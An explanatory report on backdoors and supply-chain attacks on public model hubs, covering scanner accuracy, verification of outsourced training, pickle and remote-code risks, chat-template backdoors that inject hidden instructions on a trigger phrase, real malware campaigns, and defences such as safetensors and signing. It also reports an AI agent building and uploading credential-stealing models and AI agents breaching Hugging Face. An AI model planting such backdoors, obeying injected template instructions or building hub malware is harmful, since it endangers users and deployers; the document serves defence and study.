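| 100% (counting SUSPICIOUS) | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| 16% | 80 | 15,984 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner can flag at most about 0.08% of clean models. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,700 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models can't rule out a rate of about 20%. Hasan and Hossain's method flagged one of six clean models. They report a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, but that is the rate per prompt, and a victim needs the rate per model.

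Tanveer refined the rules on some of the same models and says that the counts don't estimate accuracy on models in general. He presents the scanner as a way to decide which models to examine more closely.

A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If the company rescans the 1,079 models in the 1% row with another scanner that has the same error rates, about 64 backdoored and 10 clean models remain, and 86% of the alarms are correct. This assumes the two scanners make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if the same rare tokens cause errors in both. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a second score. Anyone can type it in and see whether the model misbehaves, so the company can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes instead of discarding a clean model.

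### Checking the work of a hired trainer

A client who hires a trainer has an advantage over someone who downloads a model, because it knows what the trainer was supposed to do. Jia and colleagues use this to check the process instead of the product. The client sends the same piece of work to several cloud providers and compares the results:

1. The client splits the training into short stretches. One main provider does all of them and returns the weights after each.
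2. For a few stretches, which the main provider can't predict, the client sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other providers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves on a set of test inputs.
4. Honest providers' models differ only through chance effects such as the order of the data, so the differences between them are small and similar. The client looks for this tight cluster and applies a statistical test of whether the main provider belongs to it.

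The client can detect a backdoor without knowing what it looks like, as long as honestly trained models behave alike. Learning a backdoor alongside the ordinary task changes a model's behaviour more than chance does. In 15 test runs with 16 providers each, half of them malicious and using eight different attacks, the method misjudged one provider out of 240, an honest one it flagged as malicious.

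Jia and colleagues assume that malicious providers don't collude or plant the same backdoor. The statistical test also needs about six honest providers, though variants of the method can work with fewer. They tested the method only on classifiers, and knew of no suitable way to measure differences in behaviour between models that generate text.

The extra computation depends on how much the client checks. In the CIFAR-10 example, training was divided into 45 stretches. Having 15 other providers each repeat the same five adds 75 stretches, about 1.7 times the original computation. If the main provider tampers with only one stretch, the client has an 11% chance of checking it. If it tampers with 20, the chance of checking at least one is about 96%. A backdoor from a single early stretch also tends to fade as honest training continues. With three providers in total instead of 16, the same five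 checks would add only 22% to the computation, but the evidence would be much weaker.

Comparison also gives some force to the argument that a company wouldn't risk its reputation, since the client finds out which provider cheated.

Cryptography offers a stricter check. The client fixes the dataset D, the training program and the random seed s, and the trainer returns the weights Θ with a proof that Θ = Train(D, s). The client can verify this proof with far less computation than training requires. The training can also run inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. Jia and colleagues consider these techniques too computationally demanding for deep networks at present.

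The proof has to cover the randomness used in training. If it shows only that some seed produces these weights, the trainer can still run the program many times and deliver the most vulnerable result, as in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' simulation. The trainer can also tamper with the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor for random Fourier features. The order of the examples matters too. Jia and colleagues mention an attack that plants a backdoor just by reordering clean data.

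The client can prevent the trainer from manipulating the random seed by choosing the seed itself. If the trainer doesn't trust the client either, the trainer can first commit to a secret number, and the client then announces its own. They add the two numbers to get the seed, so neither side can control the result. The program must derive all its random choices from that seed, including the starting weights and the order of the data.

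With such a proof, the trainer can no longer choose the weights, so the large set W_model shrinks to a single element. The risk from data outsourcing remains. If D contains stickered stop signs with the wrong label, the trainer can follow the client's instructions exactly, provide a valid proof, and still return a backdoored network.

Neither method helps with a model that is already on a hub. The training is over, so the downloader can't send parts of it to other providers, and the uploader has usually published neither the full data nor the seed. Someone who had all of that could repeat the training, but would then have little reason to download the weights. A public proof from the uploader would tie the weights to a particular dataset and program, but the downloader would still have to inspect both.

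### Adding noise to the inputs

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain kinds of inspection, so disabling a backdoor without finding it is an attractive option. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one way to do this, in which the victim adds random noise to each input, classifies many noisy copies, and takes the majority answer. A little noise leaves an ordinary stop sign recognisable but destroys a delicate trigger. For example, if the trigger is a 256-bit signature and the noise flips each bit with a probability of 10%, the signature survives intact about twice in a trillion attempts.

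The victim can do this to any model it can query. It needs no clean data, and all it needs to know about the trigger is roughly how large a change it makes, because the noise has to be larger. An attacker who expects the noise can choose a bigger trigger or a different kind. A yellow sticker on a stop sign remains visible through noise that would ruin a faint pattern, and a malicious trainer can include noisy pictures of the sticker in the training data so that the network learns to recognise it despite the noise.

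Enough noise would hide the sticker, but it would also make the network less accurate on ordinary signs. Keeping the type and amount of noise secret helps only somewhat, because the model remains accurate over a limited range of noise and the attacker can prepare the trigger for all of it.

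## How public model hubs spread malicious models

In 2017 the most popular source of pretrained networks was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page for users of the Caffe machine-learning software. It listed 39 models for tasks such as recognising flowers, faces and types of car. Gu and colleagues found that each entry usually linked to a short note on the code-sharing site GitHub, which gave a web address for the weights and a hash to check them against. The weights were often too large for GitHub, so they were stored on an outside server.

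Anyone who edited the wiki could add a backdoored model, or change an existing entry to link to their own note, which would give the correct hash for the backdoored file. An attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file during download if the connection was unencrypted. In these last two cases, the file would no longer match the listed hash. Caffe's download script checked the hash, but someone who downloaded the file by hand might not.

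Gu and colleagues found that one well-known model, Network in Network, had a hash that did not match its file. The model's note had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The cause was probably innocent, since the author may have updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash, but a malicious swap would presumably have gone unnoticed too. Another 22 notes gave no hash. Scripts also existed to convert Caffe models for six other frameworks, including TensorFlow and Apple's Core ML, so a malicious model could have reached people who had never used Caffe.

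Hugging Face, today's largest hub, had 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that each hold one model's files) on 26 November 2026, according to Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, wrote that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform and announced that NVIDIA had agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed, and regulators still had to clear it as of 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

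### Three dangers in one download

Besides the weights, a repository for a language model usually has a configuration file that describes the architecture and files used to prepare text for the model. It sometimes also has Python code. An attacker can use any of these.

| | Backdoored weights | Load-time code execution | Altered companion file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the attack sits | In the numbers that training sets | In the model file or the code that comes with it | In a file such as the chat template, which formats every prompt |
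| When it takes effect | When an input contains the trigger | When the victim loads the model | At every prompt, or only at those with a trigger |
| What it affects first | The model's answers | The victim's computer | The model's answers |
| Whether fine-tuning removes it | Sometimes | No, because the program has already run | No, if the victim keeps the file |

Code that runs when a model is loaded is ordinary malware delivered in a model file. The attacker needs no trigger and no access to the finished product's inputs. This malware can also lead to backdoors, because someone who can run programs on a developer's computer can alter the training data stored there. The developer's next model could then have a backdoor even if the developer trains it from scratch.

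### How loading a model can run a program

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. One reason is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects to a file, which PyTorch long used for its model files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can call functions on the computer that opens it. In a harmless model file, they call functions that create tables of numbers. An attacker can add a call to a different function, which the computer will run while loading the model. Newer formats store only the numbers and a description of them.

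The other reason is that some models need their own code. Hugging Face's Transformers library already contains the code for common architectures, so a configuration file is enough for those. Researchers who invent a new kind of layer have to supply the Python code that computes it. Transformers runs this code if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`, and the code can then do anything the user's own programs can do.

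Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found around 45,000 repositories with custom code across Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Hugging Face had about 2.1 million models when the study appeared in January 2026, so even if all 45,000 were there, they would make up only about 2% of its models. But well-known models can come with custom code too. The study's example of a user who turns on the option to trust remote code is someone loading DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models. Users who have to trust remote code for a famous model may well do the same for an unknown one.

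Siddiq and colleagues traced which Python files can run when a model is loaded and searched them for security weaknesses and for patterns typical of malware. A weakness can be as mild as an outdated hash function, so the number of weaknesses does not show how many attacks there were. They also read more than 600 developer discussions. They report that unsafe default settings are widespread, that the five platforms enforce security unevenly, and that many developers are confused about what running remote code involves.

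SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw that could expose users even if they had followed Hugging Face's security advice and set `trust_remote_code` to false. An attacker could put code in a model's configuration file, and Transformers would run it during an ordinary load. The security company Pluto Security disclosed the flaw in June.

### Backdoors in the chat template

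A language model receives a conversation as a single piece of text, with markers that show who wrote each part. A small program called the chat template converts the conversation into this form before every reply. GGUF, the file format in which most people get compressed language models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Other formats keep it in a separate file.

Whoever controls the template controls what the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used this in February 2026 to build a backdoor that leaves the weights unchanged. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m. The attacker picks a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π, and replaces T with

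T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. It puts a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, where models usually give text the most authority, ahead of any instructions from the company that deploys the model. The user doesn't see the hidden instruction in the chat window.

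Fogel and colleagues tested backdoors that use hidden instructions on 18 models from seven families, using four programs to run them. When the trigger was present and the hidden instruction was to answer incorrectly, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. They found no measurable loss without the trigger. When the hidden instruction was to include a web address of the attacker's choice, the models did so more than 80% of the time.

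The altered templates also redirected agents' use of tools in tests covering 3,868 episodes from two benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks' own defences against injected instructions stopped them. Those defences look for malicious text in what users, web pages and tools send to the model. The template's instruction is part of the prompt's own structure, so they don't check it.

The template attack costs almost nothing, and it relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which developers are always trying to improve.

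A template backdoor would probably escape every check a victim could run on the weights, since they are the same as the clean model's. But a template is readable text, so someone who opens it and knows what it should contain can find the extra lines in minutes, though few people seem to do so. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the poisoned files that Fogel and colleagues submitted.

### From upload to product

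Several parties may handle a model between its developer and the final product, and an attacker can intervene at each stage.

| Stage | What normally happens | How an attacker can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload | A developer publishes the weights and companion files | Open a new account, or take over an existing one |
| Listing | The hub shows the model's name, author, downloads and likes | Imitate a known name, or inflate the numbers |
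| Download | A user's software fetches the files and loads them | Break into the hub, or swap the files on the way |
| Conversion | Someone else compresses the model and uploads the smaller copy | Make the copy and alter it |
| Fine-tuning | Another developer trains the model further and publishes the result | Supply poisoned data, or let the developer pass on an attack from the original |
| Product | A company builds the model into an application | Present the trigger, if the attack has one |

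### New accounts and borrowed names

Anyone can open an account, but a new account has no reputation, so attackers often imitate a known name. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a fake OpenAI repository with code that stole data from the user's computer. Within 18 hours it topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The attackers probably inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Investigators also found six more repositories with similar code, some named after DeepSeek and Qwen models.

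A campaign that began in September used repositories that posed as tiny test versions of Qwen2, an older family of open models from China. Pluto Security traced it to 31 repositories under seven accounts, according to a Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, whose owners might load a tiny model just to check that their set-up works.

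The most popular fake contained a script but no neural network. If the user had allowed remote code, the script ran and used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. By 28 October, this repository had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners check for known malware and dangerous file types, and they did not flag the script as harmful.

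Pluto Security stresses that a download does not necessarily mean an infection. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or less than 20 cents per download, which suggests that most downloads did not lead to long periods of mining. Removing the fakes was slow. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the first accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out, a copy of the most popular fake was still online under another account.

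Fake models no longer take much human effort to produce. On 24 November 2026 an AI agent built a fake Llama model and published it on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog. The files stole credentials from any machine that loaded them with remote code allowed. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malicious code published the agent's access keys. The leak let JFrog identify the agent and some of its other tasks, but not who was directing it.

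Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It had no weights, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine of them were only tests of how the hub's software loads files. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### Altered copies of real models

Imitating a brand is risky because the real company may notice. An altered copy of a model attracts less suspicion because strangers routinely upload copies to hubs. Developers of large models mostly publish the full-precision weights, and volunteers compress them and upload the GGUF files that people run on their own computers. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories as of April 2026. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the compressed models on the platform.

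"Uncensored" or "abliterated" models are versions with the safety training removed. The original developer usually doesn't offer these, so people who want one have to get it from a third party. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such tags in July.

All five malicious models in Düzgün's November scan carried one of these labels. Düzgün, who works on the security project Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face. The five models came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected is probably lower, because one person can download a model several times.

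Two of the files had a remote-control program for Windows attached after the end of the weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed at the start of the file, so it ignored the extra program, and the models worked normally. The hidden program did nothing by itself, but the attacker then changed the chat template so that the model began its replies with a command for the user to run, which started the program.

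The attacker took these steps days apart. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the account was new and created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two held real models with harmless templates, which the attacker replaced on 26 November. A user who read the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, but software that automatically fetches the latest version would have downloaded the altered one later. These two models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads.

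The other three models had a backdoor in the template much like the one in Fogel and colleagues' experiments. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script. This is only dangerous if the model works as an agent with permission to run commands. A backdoor attacker normally has to get the trigger into the model's input, but this phrase is so common that users type it themselves. The method had been public for over a year, since Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that GGUF templates can carry hidden instructions.

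By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But one of the files was still available that day from Ollama, a platform for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed by hash that the file was the same. A hub that removes a model from its own site can't recall copies from other hubs or from users' computers.

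### Hijacked accounts and the breach of the hub

An attacker who takes over an established account doesn't need to imitate anyone. Siddiq and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who steals a maintainer's password or access token and uploads a changed model to the real repository. The new version keeps the author's name, any badges and the download count. It also reaches existing users, because much software refers to a model only by its name and downloads whatever files are currently there. For the same reason, if an author deletes an account and the hub lets somebody else register the old name, programs that still refer to it may download the new owner's files.

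Siddiq and colleagues also consider attacks on the path between the hub and the user. Many companies keep local copies of downloaded models. An attacker can alter such a copy without changing the original on the hub, and the company's software will load the altered version each time.

A breach of the hub would be worse, because one intruder could in principle change any model. Hugging Face was breached in July 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the intruder was a system of AI agents that got in through a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's software for processing uploaded data, which let it run code on the company's machines. The agents then stole cloud credentials and moved to other internal systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). The dataset's uploader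 was in a sense a data supplier, but the dataset carried a program rather than poisoned examples.

The agents do not appear to have changed any model. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that run on the platform.

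Hugging Face later found no unauthorised code change or software package that had gone out to users, and no sign that the intruder had written to a database from the machines the company examined. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the lack of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder was unable to publish one, but several months have passed and nobody has reported an altered model. A user who wants more certainty could compare a model's hash with that of a copy downloaded before July.

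### What derived models inherit

Once a model is on a hub, other people build on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, the October 2026 study of carelessness among developers, also measured how far problems spread this way. It started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026. The database flags three kinds of problem: files that can run code when a user loads them, suspicious additions to the architecture that could act as a backdoor, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

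A model can be flagged without anyone having bad intentions. The flagged model that appears most often in other people's code is one Hugging Face made to test its own software. The one with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an image model published by its developer, Ultralytics. The 16,977 flagged models have a possible opening for an attack, but presumably far fewer contain an actual attack.

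The study's main example is distilbert-student, a small language model that classifies the sentiment of a text. It has had over 655,000 downloads even though Protect AI flagged its weights file for code execution. Its name appears in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces, and five of the code repositories also publish ready-to-run software bundles that contain it. Other developers have fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which use a safer file format.

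Across the whole set, 136 flagged models had 419 known derivatives, of which 43, about 10%, were also flagged. By comparison, Protect AI had flagged at most about 1.2% of the repositories it had scanned by January 2026, since it had already scanned 1.4 million by April 2025. This suggests that derived models inherit problems, most likely because developers save the new model in the same file format as the old one. The true share may be higher than 10%, since many derivatives of distilbert-student had not been scanned.

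Uploaders declared a parent model for 3,765 of the flagged models, but only 57 of these parents are themselves flagged, so inheritance explains few of the flags. Most of the problems seem to have started with the derived model, for instance when someone fine-tuned a model from a safe file and saved the result as a pickle. However, the study relies on uploaders to declare a model's origin, which an attacker has good reason to omit.

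The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see what developers do with flagged models. They found no code that checked where a model came from or cleaned it before use. Some developers had set `trust_remote_code` to true on the line that loads a flagged model. The study would have missed any company that checks models before they reach its code or loads them on an isolated machine. But if such checks were common in code, at least a few of the hundreds of repositories would probably contain one.

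### When the uploader is honest

Suppose a university group downloads an image network, fine-tunes it on its own photographs of road signs and publishes the result under its real name. A camera firm confirms that the group is genuine and uses the model. If the original network had a backdoor, the firm's model may have it too, although neither the group nor its photographs were malicious. Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor without removing it.

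The group could also start from a clean network and fine-tune it on a public dataset that includes mislabeled pictures of stop signs with stickers on them. The attacker would then be supplying data to the group, while the firm would face the model outsourcing threat. Only the group could check the pictures for bad labels, and it has no particular reason to.

Volunteers who compress models can pass on an attack in the same way, and can even activate a backdoor that appears only after quantization. Users would naturally blame the volunteer. If the original has an altered chat template, the conversion tool will normally copy it into the new file.

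Honest uploaders can also introduce vulnerabilities. Siddiq and colleagues mention people who publish insecure start-up code or leave passwords in their files without understanding the risk. Attackers can exploit these mistakes later.

In all these cases, checking who uploaded the model doesn't help, because the uploader is who they claim to be. A victim would have to know every model it was derived from and the data used at each step, and hubs rarely have this information.

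### Why backdoored weights are missing from the record

None of the reports on these incidents describes a backdoor in a model's weights. The fake OpenAI and Qwen2 repositories and the AI agent's models used code that runs during loading. The altered GGUF files used templates, and two of them also contained a hidden program. The three templates that respond to "What is" are backdoors on a public hub, since they have a trigger and a hidden behaviour, but the weights distributed with them were apparently ordinary.

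One explanation is that criminals don't need backdoored weights. The Qwen2 impostor, for example, made money without supplying a model. Code that runs immediately can steal a password or mine cryptocurrency within minutes. A backdoor in the weights helps the attacker only if the victim puts the model into a product, the backdoor survives whatever the victim does to the model, and the attacker can then present the trigger.

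Such backdoors may also exist without anyone having noticed. Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 chat templates and checked for extra data after the weights. It could not have found a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model file has the same structure as a clean one and differs only in its numbers. A search for these backdoors has to analyse or run the models, which takes far more computing time. It would also raise about 3,300 false alarms on Hugging Face if it flagged one clean model in a thousand.

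Even for ordinary malware, the counts depend heavily on the method, and neither count below is an estimate of how many models on the hub would harm their users. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, about one in 650,000, but the scan missed the AI agent's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier, and could only find the kinds of attack it looked for. Protect AI's database has nearly 17,000 entries because it includes models that are merely unsafe to load.

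Some of these attacks were discovered because of the attackers' mistakes. Pluto Security found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account, and the AI agent was exposed when it stole its own keys. Victims and researchers can also notice mining programs slowing down servers or stolen data being sent out. A backdoor in the weights does nothing until its trigger appears, and even then a single wrong answer looks much like an ordinary mistake. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that backdoored models are rare.

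## What scanning, safe file formats and signatures protect against

Most attacks that researchers have found on model hubs used ordinary malware, and most protections for downloaded models aim to stop it. Scanning examines the files, safe formats restrict what they can contain, and signatures confirm who published them. None of these protections checks how a model responds to a trigger, so anyone worried about backdoored weights still has to inspect the model or screen its inputs.

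### Scanning files before anyone loads them

A file scanner reads a model file without loading it. In a pickle file, it finds which functions the instructions would call and compares them with a list. A scanner with a denylist flags any file that calls a function known to be dangerous, such as one that runs a command on the computer, but it misses dangerous functions that nobody has added to the list. A scanner with an allowlist accepts only files whose functions are all on a list of those that harmless models need, so it also rejects harmless models that do something unusual.

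*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compared several tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models from the test set of *PickleBall* (2025), which introduced an allowlist tool of the same name. ModelShield, in the last row, is Ali and Case's own tool and works differently from the others.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged (of 252) |
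| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleBall | Allowlist | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and other rules | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Denylist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Run-time detection | 47 | 0 |

PickleBall caught every malicious model in its own test set but rejected a fifth of the harmless ones, and that test set may have favored it. False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. When Ali and Case ran the file scanners on 10,000 models from public hubs, the scanners together flagged 565, of which only 8 (about 1.4%) were malicious. Researchers have also shown that attackers can get malicious files past file scanners.

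Hugging Face scans every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV, checks pickle files with PickleScan, and searches for passwords left in by mistake. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan the models. The hub displays the most serious verdict, or the label "Safe" if no scanner reports a problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) also looked at four other hubs, including Kaggle and PyTorch Hub, and found no documented scanning on any of them.

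With Hugging Face's permission, they then uploaded six models that exploited flaws they had discovered in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and loading models. Details of the flaws had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face labeled three of the models "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth got no final label because one scanner never finished. The two "Safe" models were Skops files. Hugging Face itself introduced Skops, but none of the scanners supported the format, so "Not checked" would have been more accurate. The hub also labeled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a custom layer, even though the layer did nothing.

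Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. That is reasonable if the scanners support the model's format, but users can't tell from a "Safe" label whether the format is supported.

Even a perfect scanner of this kind would miss backdoored weights, because a backdoored network calls the same functions as a clean one. Altered chat templates can also get past scanners, as the ones Fogel and colleagues submitted to Hugging Face did.

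### Watching what a model does

Run-time detection means running a model in a controlled environment and recording its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. Loading a harmless model can produce thousands of these calls, most of them from the machine-learning library rather than the model file.

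ModelShield therefore tags each system call with the model operation that caused it, and keeps track of the tag when the model starts other programs. It then compares the sequence of tagged calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In one pattern, the model opens a file of secret keys, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. Reading the file does not raise an alarm by itself, because libraries sometimes open sensitive files for innocent reasons.

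ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. It missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones:

- 23 ran without doing anything harmful during the test. Of these, 16 only printed some text.
- Nine did not suit the test computer. Five needed missing software packages, and ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case had installed them. The other four targeted Windows.
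- Four were broken or referred to a file that did not exist.
- One contained nothing malicious and was in the wrong group.

Whether the 23 count as failures depends on what the user wants to know. A file that prints a message when it loads does no damage, but its uploader has shown that they can run code on the user's computer. A cautious company would want to reject the file, and a file scanner is more useful for that decision.

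Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, and describe two of these as real malware. One was disguised as a Qwen2 model. Its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes, while a real one would have been about 300 megabytes, and loading it gave the attacker remote control of the computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. The other was disguised as a small add-on for an existing model, and it collected information about the computer and sent it out. By 19 August, further scanning of 224,164 models had turned up another 105 malicious ones, including two more cases of real malware.

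The file scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. This comparison favours ModelShield, which found all 41. A fairer comparison uses the 10,000 models that Ali and Case also checked with file scanners, where ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models. Eight is too few to estimate a rate, but the result roughly agrees with the 56% that ModelShield caught in the first test. Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

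ModelShield is a research tool with public code, which a hub or company would have to run itself. It takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, but some models take much longer, which raises the average to 17.8 seconds. One machine can therefore check about 4,900 models a day. At that rate, a hundred machines could check all of Hugging Face's models in about a week, but Ali and Case only tested files of up to 5 gigabytes, and many language models are larger.

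Malicious code in a model can also stay inactive during the test and run later, for instance when the model receives a certain input. Run-time detection has a more basic limit with backdoored weights, because a network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign makes the same system calls as one that classifies it correctly.

### Formats that store only numbers

The most direct way to keep code out of a weights file is to use a format that has no place for code, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced. A safetensors file starts with a list of the tables of weights it contains, giving each table's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file. The weights themselves follow. The loading software only reads the list and copies the numbers into memory, whereas loading a pickle file involves carrying out instructions stored in the file.

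*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that Hugging Face also released a tool that automatically converts PyTorch models to safetensors. Conversion does not remove a backdoor, because it leaves every weight unchanged. If Gu and colleagues had saved their road-sign network as safetensors, it would still have classified stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs.

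*PickleBall* tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that pickle files were still common and their monthly downloads were rising. These download counts probably overstate the danger somewhat, because a repository can offer the same weights in both pickle and a safer format, and the counts don't show which one people loaded. PyTorch has also added an option that restricts pickle loading to tensors and simple data types.

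A model needs an architecture as well as a file of numbers. If the architecture comes from Python code in the same repository, the user is again running a stranger's code. Some formats avoid this by describing the whole model in a data file. Keras and Skops do this in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and both offered it as a safer alternative to pickle.

The six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found let an attacker run any code during loading despite these protections. In four of them, the file contained only a description, but the loading software built program objects from it without checking carefully enough which ones it was creating. In the other two, the software accepted an older kind of file that can contain code, and loaded it without the usual protections or a warning. The developers have since fixed all six. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading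 untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and that it no longer regarded Keras's "safe mode" as a security boundary.

The name "safe mode" seems to have reassured people more than it should have. In a small survey, 53 participants rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The share worried about malicious code fell from 83% to 15%.

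ONNX, a format that works with many machine-learning libraries, goes further and allows only a fixed set of mathematical operations. This gives an attacker far fewer operations to exploit, but some models can't be expressed in ONNX, and it is better suited to running finished models than to training them further.

### Flaws in the loading software

In 2026 researchers disclosed several similar flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries. The `trust_remote_code` setting normally lets users refuse to run code from a repository, but this refusal did not always work.

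The flaw in the Transformers library that let a configuration file run code affected only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had installed the optional kernels package. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks before the fix spread, but only 1.7 million downloads of kernels. The kernels figure is the better estimate of how many installations an attacker could have reached, though neither figure is a count of people. Pluto Security argues that kernels is most common on servers with graphics processors, which attackers value most.

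Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026 in version 5.3.0, without drawing much attention to it. Nearly three months later, about 23% of weekly installs were still vulnerable versions.

OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the setting in a model's own files could override the user's refusal. It affected one type of image model in Transformers 5.2.0. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which saved a repository's code on the user's computer before asking for consent but did not run it without consent.

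In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Mascellino (2026) reports three serious flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. All three arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so the check did not always cover the code that ran. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, moved the check to the loading step.

A safetensors file would not have helped in these cases, because the code came from elsewhere in the repository. Updating the library helps only against flaws that somebody has found and fixed.

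### What a signature confirms

A published hash protects a file only if the attacker can't also change the hash. On the Caffe wiki, anyone could. A digital signature solves this problem because signing the hash requires a key that only the publisher holds.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The publisher lists every file f₁ … f_k in the model with its hash H and signs the list with a private key:

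M = { (f₁, H(f₁)), …, (f_k, H(f_k)) }

σ = Sign(private key, M)

The user recomputes each hash from the downloaded files, compares it with the list M, and uses the publisher's public key to check that σ is a valid signature on M. Changing even one weight changes a hash, and changing the list invalidates the signature.

Signatures should cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only some files, which leaves chat templates and configuration files open to tampering. Signing the whole bundle and checking it before use would have stopped the attack in that study.

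Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning models have a supply chain problem and that hubs should start with signing. Hugging Face has long let uploaders sign their changes with personal keys, but fewer than 2% of models use this. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software that doesn't require publishers to look after a key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and signs with a temporary key. Sigstore confirms that the key belongs to that account and records the signature in a public log.

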